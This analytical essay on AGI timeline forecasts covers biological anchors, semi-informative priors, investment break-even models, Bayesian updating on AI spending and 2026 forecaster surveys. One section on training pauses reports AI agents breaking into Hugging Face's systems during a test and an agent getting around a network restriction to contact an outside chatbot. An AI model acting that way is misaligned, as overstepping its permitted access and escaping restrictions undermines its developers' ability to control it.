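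The ceiling would affect developers gradually. If chips last six years, the money invested in working chips would still grow by 44% in the first year after the ceiling and by 31% in the second, because developers would buy far more chips than they retired.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

In the best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she meant a model that would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25 if it were copied and used everywhere. Such a model might fall somewhat short of AGI.

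Cotra started from the human brain, so she called her method "biological anchors". A synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, fires about once a second. If each firing counts as one to ten operations, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many operations a second, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than evolution's.

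She then extrapolated from existing models how much training a model of that size would need. The answer depended heavily on how long each task takes, because a model needs many attempts to learn something, and a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million at a one-second task. Her three central versions ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and the full distribution spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Near the expensive end, training would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, according to *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary by her colleague Karnofsky.

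Cotra used Apollo to help set a limit on spending in her model. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. She thought a company might spend $100 billion on one by 2040, since the leading companies already held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow against their market value. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she capped the cost at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, by reference to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Once spending reached that cap, it would grow only with GDP.

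Both programs had peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, so Cotra's cap of 1% was more than twice as high as her precedents. Today's capital expenditure doesn't exceed the cap, because the cap applies only to the computing for a single training run. Cotra thought a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final run. At the cap, that would be 2% to 10% of GDP, and AI spending in 2026 is near the bottom of that range.

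Her model gave about a 46% probability that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2050, and she took 2050 as her median date. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about some of the same inputs. They expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5. They also expected the price of computing to fall more slowly than she did. Using their answers instead of hers moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. But Hadshar notes that their forecast of $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 was already too low in 2023.

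Cotra's forecast of spending was much more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that she was close on both spending and the price of computing. Her main error was on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data show it tripling each year. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

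The growth rate changes the date by many years when the required increase in compute is large. If a transformative model needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, developers would reach that level in about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for more general abilities and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, later argued that using single values for such inputs made the model's range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

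The retrospective describes her conclusion as twenty years too late, but this compares her forecast only with other forecasts. In 2025 another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into a later version of the model and got a date of 2030. That corrects the model's growth rate for computing but doesn't test its assumption about how much computing AGI needs, which nobody will know until someone builds it.

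The same uncertainty affects estimates of what an Apollo-sized project could achieve. Epoch AI calculated that a national project spending the same share of GDP as Apollo or the Manhattan Project did at its peak could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times GPT-4's. Cotra's requirements assume the methods of 2020, so comparing the run with them means adjusting for seven years of better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3.0 a year, the run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, well above the lowest of her three central estimates. If the factor is 1.3, the run would reach only about an eighth of that estimate.

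### Davidson's trials

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson avoided estimating how much computing AGI needs. In his 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much work and computing went into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable on that evidence alone.

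He treated research as a series of trials, each of which might have produced AGI and didn't. The longer the run of failures, the lower the chance that the next trial succeeds. If the first trial had a chance of 1 in *X*, *n* trials have failed and *m* more are coming, the chance of success in those *m* trials, on his usual settings, is

*m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

If each calendar year counts as a trial, 65 trials had failed by the end of 2020 and 16 remained until the end of 2036. A traditional rule that gives the first trial an even chance of success (*X* = 2) puts the chance of success over those 16 years at 16/82, or about 20%. Davidson thought this rule far too optimistic about the first year of research. He preferred a first-year chance of 1 in 300, based partly on the record of other ambitious technologies. That lowers the result to 16/380, or about 4%.

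More research then means more trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes one version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system. A thousandfold increase therefore counts as 694 trials, however long it takes. Defining trials by computing raised the central probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate, which combined several definitions, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

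His forecasts assumed that spending on computing would rise to $1 billion by 2036. Anthropic alone spent almost six times that on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, though this was spread across many experiments and models. A version based on computing would now use up its trials much faster than he expected and give a higher probability. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version gives a 10/380, or 2.6%, probability of AGI in the following ten years, which is lower than before the boom.

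That follows from the method's design, though it seems a strange response to the past six years. Davidson excluded evidence about what AI systems can do and expected readers to add it afterward. His method is useful for showing that research spending implies little by itself.

### Slower progress after 2027, or revenue that keeps growing

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One reason, from his earlier essays, concerns **reinforcement learning**, which is training that rewards a model when it succeeds at tasks. Developers could expand it very quickly because it started small.

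If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, expanding it tenfold raises the total cost by only 9%. If it already takes half the budget, the same expansion makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord also argues, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), that reinforcement learning needs very large increases in compute for each further gain. Progress would then slow even if total spending kept growing at its recent rate.

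Ord is right that the cheap expansion can happen only once. But developers may still find another source of cheap gains, as they did with reinforcement learning. The period of slower progress he expects has also barely had time to begin.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has considered extrapolating AI companies' revenue. A forecaster chooses an amount of revenue that only very capable AI could earn, then works out when revenue would reach it if current growth continued. Revenue is useful for this because it measures what customers find worth paying for and limits how long companies can keep increasing their spending.

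In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion, nearly a third of today's US GDP, in early 2031. If it doubled every year, it would get there in late 2033. The growth rate changes the date less than one might expect. But the $10 trillion target is arbitrary, because nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to AGI, and competition could keep revenue low even if the systems were extremely capable.

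Revenue could also lag behind ability, because a laboratory might use its best system for research before selling it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project has guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could complete tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. A company could reach that point with much less than $10 trillion in revenue.

### What more money can't hurry

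Research usually gets harder as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The density of transistors on chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

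At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. AI companies' spending has grown far faster than that, so diminishing returns may not have slowed their progress yet. Diminishing returns would matter more once spending reached a ceiling, unless AI systems did the additional research. AI may also differ from the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. Algorithms have recently improved faster than Cotra's older data suggested, though more people and chips have also gone into improving them.

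Some steps also have to wait for others. Engineers can't study how a model fails before they have trained it. Suppose that the path to AGI would take ten years at current effort, and that 40% of it consists of steps that nobody can hurry. If extra money makes the rest *s* times faster, the path takes

4 + 6/*s* years.

If four years of a ten-year project can't be shortened at any budget, doubling the speed of the rest brings the total down to seven years, and making the rest ten times faster brings it to 4.6 years.

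Diminishing returns make this worse. If speed grew only with the square root of spending, cutting the wait to seven years would take four times the budget, and cutting it to 4.6 years would take a hundred times. The 40% is made up, and the real share could be smaller if developers found ways to overlap the steps. But money alone could make the wait arbitrarily short only if the share were zero.

A shortage of money did not cause the training pauses of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on improving its security.

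In September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported.

Money can pay for more security engineers, but they still need time to find out what went wrong. A pause of a few weeks makes little difference over ten years. Frequent pauses would matter more, especially if investigations took longer as models became more capable.

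### When a crash program helps

Levin and Maas, who argue that a crash program helps only once researchers can divide up the remaining work, suggest six signs that a field has reached that point:

- researchers can list the problems whose solutions would add up to AGI;
- they know how results depend on computing, data and other inputs;
- progress depends more on equipment than on individual discoveries;
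- several approaches to each obstacle are available at once;
- experiments give answers quickly;
- well-informed companies and governments start to act as if the goal were within reach.

The field looks much closer to meeting this condition than it did in 2020, when the paper appeared. Equipment is now the largest cost at a laboratory such as Anthropic, and informed companies are acting differently. Measurements of effective compute provide part of the second item, since they help developers predict how a larger model will perform on familiar tests, but they don't predict the point at which a model becomes an AGI.

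The first item, a list of the remaining problems, is still missing. The speed of feedback varies by task. A computer can check a piece of code in seconds, so models can practice programming millions of times, but finding out whether a model can run a research project for a year may take a year.

The list may never appear if AGI depends on one last idea. Levin and Maas consider this unlikely, because earlier scientific megaprojects all needed large-scale engineering. But their examples are all projects that succeeded, so they aren't a fair sample of scientific problems.

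A government or company could also misjudge the signs. Levin and Maas accept that nine out of ten crash programs might start too early, but they think the possibility of the tenth still deserves attention. That is a reason to prepare for AGI, though it gives little support for assuming that any particular program will succeed.

### What the companies seem to believe

Levin and Maas treat funding as a signal of what informed companies believe. Wachter and Wachter quantify that signal by estimating how much more productive AI capital would have to become for the five largest spenders' investment to break even.

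In their model, a company's ideal stock of equipment is proportional to its productivity, so if productivity doubles, the company wants twice as many data centers. They estimate that the five companies had $620 billion of AI capital before the boom. This figure assumes that a quarter of the equipment wore out each year and that the $155 billion the companies invested in 2022 was just enough to replace it.

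Now let productivity rise by a factor of *B*. The companies have to enlarge their capital from $620 billion to *B* times that amount, and replace a quarter of it every year. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the required investment is

620 × (0.25 + *B* − 1 + 0.75*B*) billion dollars.

The first term is the cost of replacing old equipment in the first year, *B* − 1 is the expansion, and the last term is the cost of replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the other three years. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion that the companies have spent or should spend gives a *B* of about 2.7.

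Much of that spending is still a forecast. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, or 44% of the total, but no company had issued formal guidance for that year when they wrote. If spending in 2027 only matched their figure of $755 billion for 2026, *B* would be about 2.4.

A productivity gain of 2.7 times is also far short of AGI. By itself, it would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter compare this with the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They interpret his phrase as the equivalent of 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion altogether. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold after 2027, which would take roughly three more booms as large as the first.

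They do include scenarios with one or two more booms by 2030, and call the two-boom scenario "singularity". They give it a 25% probability by assuming an even chance of a boom in each of two years, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty. They didn't derive that figure from the investment data, so it would be wrong to cite it as the market's probability of AGI.

Even the 2.7 figure measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble. Each company may also be building as if it will win most of the market, although they can't all win. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor, the required gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But cautious managers might be investing less than they should, in which case the estimate would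 be too low.

### How much the spending should change anyone's mind

Under Bayes' rule, spending is evidence for an explanation to the extent that the spending was more likely under that explanation than under the others. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Explanation | Probability before seeing the spending | Chance of heavy spending if it is true | Probability afterward |
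|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is less than ten years away | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| AI is profitable, but AGI is further off | 50% | 70% | 59% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two middle columns in that row, divided by the sum of the three products. For AGI, that is 0.18/0.59, so heavy spending raises its probability from 20% to 31%. Most of the support goes to the explanation that AI is simply a good business, which was more likely to begin with and makes heavy spending almost as likely.

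The probability of AGI rises to 69% if we assume that companies would rarely spend this much without AGI in sight, with a 10% chance of heavy spending under each of the other two explanations. That assumption is hard to defend because cloud companies have rapidly growing revenue and many customers, and because investors have overbuilt railroads and fiber-optic networks for reasons unrelated to AGI.

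With the numbers in the table, the absence of heavy spending would have been stronger evidence than its presence. It would have cut the probability of AGI within ten years from 20% to 5%. Levin and Maas, who inferred from low spending in 2020 that AGI was probably not close, therefore had a stronger argument than people who now infer from heavy spending that it probably is.

Each company's spending also shouldn't be counted as separate evidence, because the companies read the same research and watch one another's plans, and some are building mainly for fear of falling behind. If five companies had instead decided independently, each with the chances of heavy spending given in the table, the probability of AGI would rise to about 58%.

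The starting probability can cause a similar error. A forecaster who settled on 20% after watching AI systems improve has already used much of the evidence that persuaded the companies to invest. Treating the companies' investment as new evidence would count part of that earlier evidence twice.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters who have seen the same spending disagree by decades. The table draws on the July 2026 question list of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute on its panels of experts and superforecasters. It also includes a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, from a May article in The Decoder.

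| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | An AI system builds its successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
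| Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Metaculus users put the weaker of their two milestones four years before the stronger one. The Institute's definition is stricter still, since a system that failed in a single occupation wouldn't meet it. The Institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

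Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Clark works at a company that is trying to build such systems, so he knows more about recent progress than most people and has more reason to expect it to continue. Metaculus users choose to answer questions about AI, and may be more interested in it and more impressed by it than the Institute's panelists are. The Institute has said its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on AI benchmarks.

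Forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In 2022, the Institute's superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, using a definition based on cheap AI that could fully replace human labor. Wachter and Wachter report a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey.

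Spending and AI capabilities both rose over the same period, so the surveys can't separate their effects. People who think scaling up current methods will be enough can multiply the growth rates and get a date around 2030. Those who think a new idea is needed have no growth rate for it, and the companies' large budgets give them little reason to change their dates.
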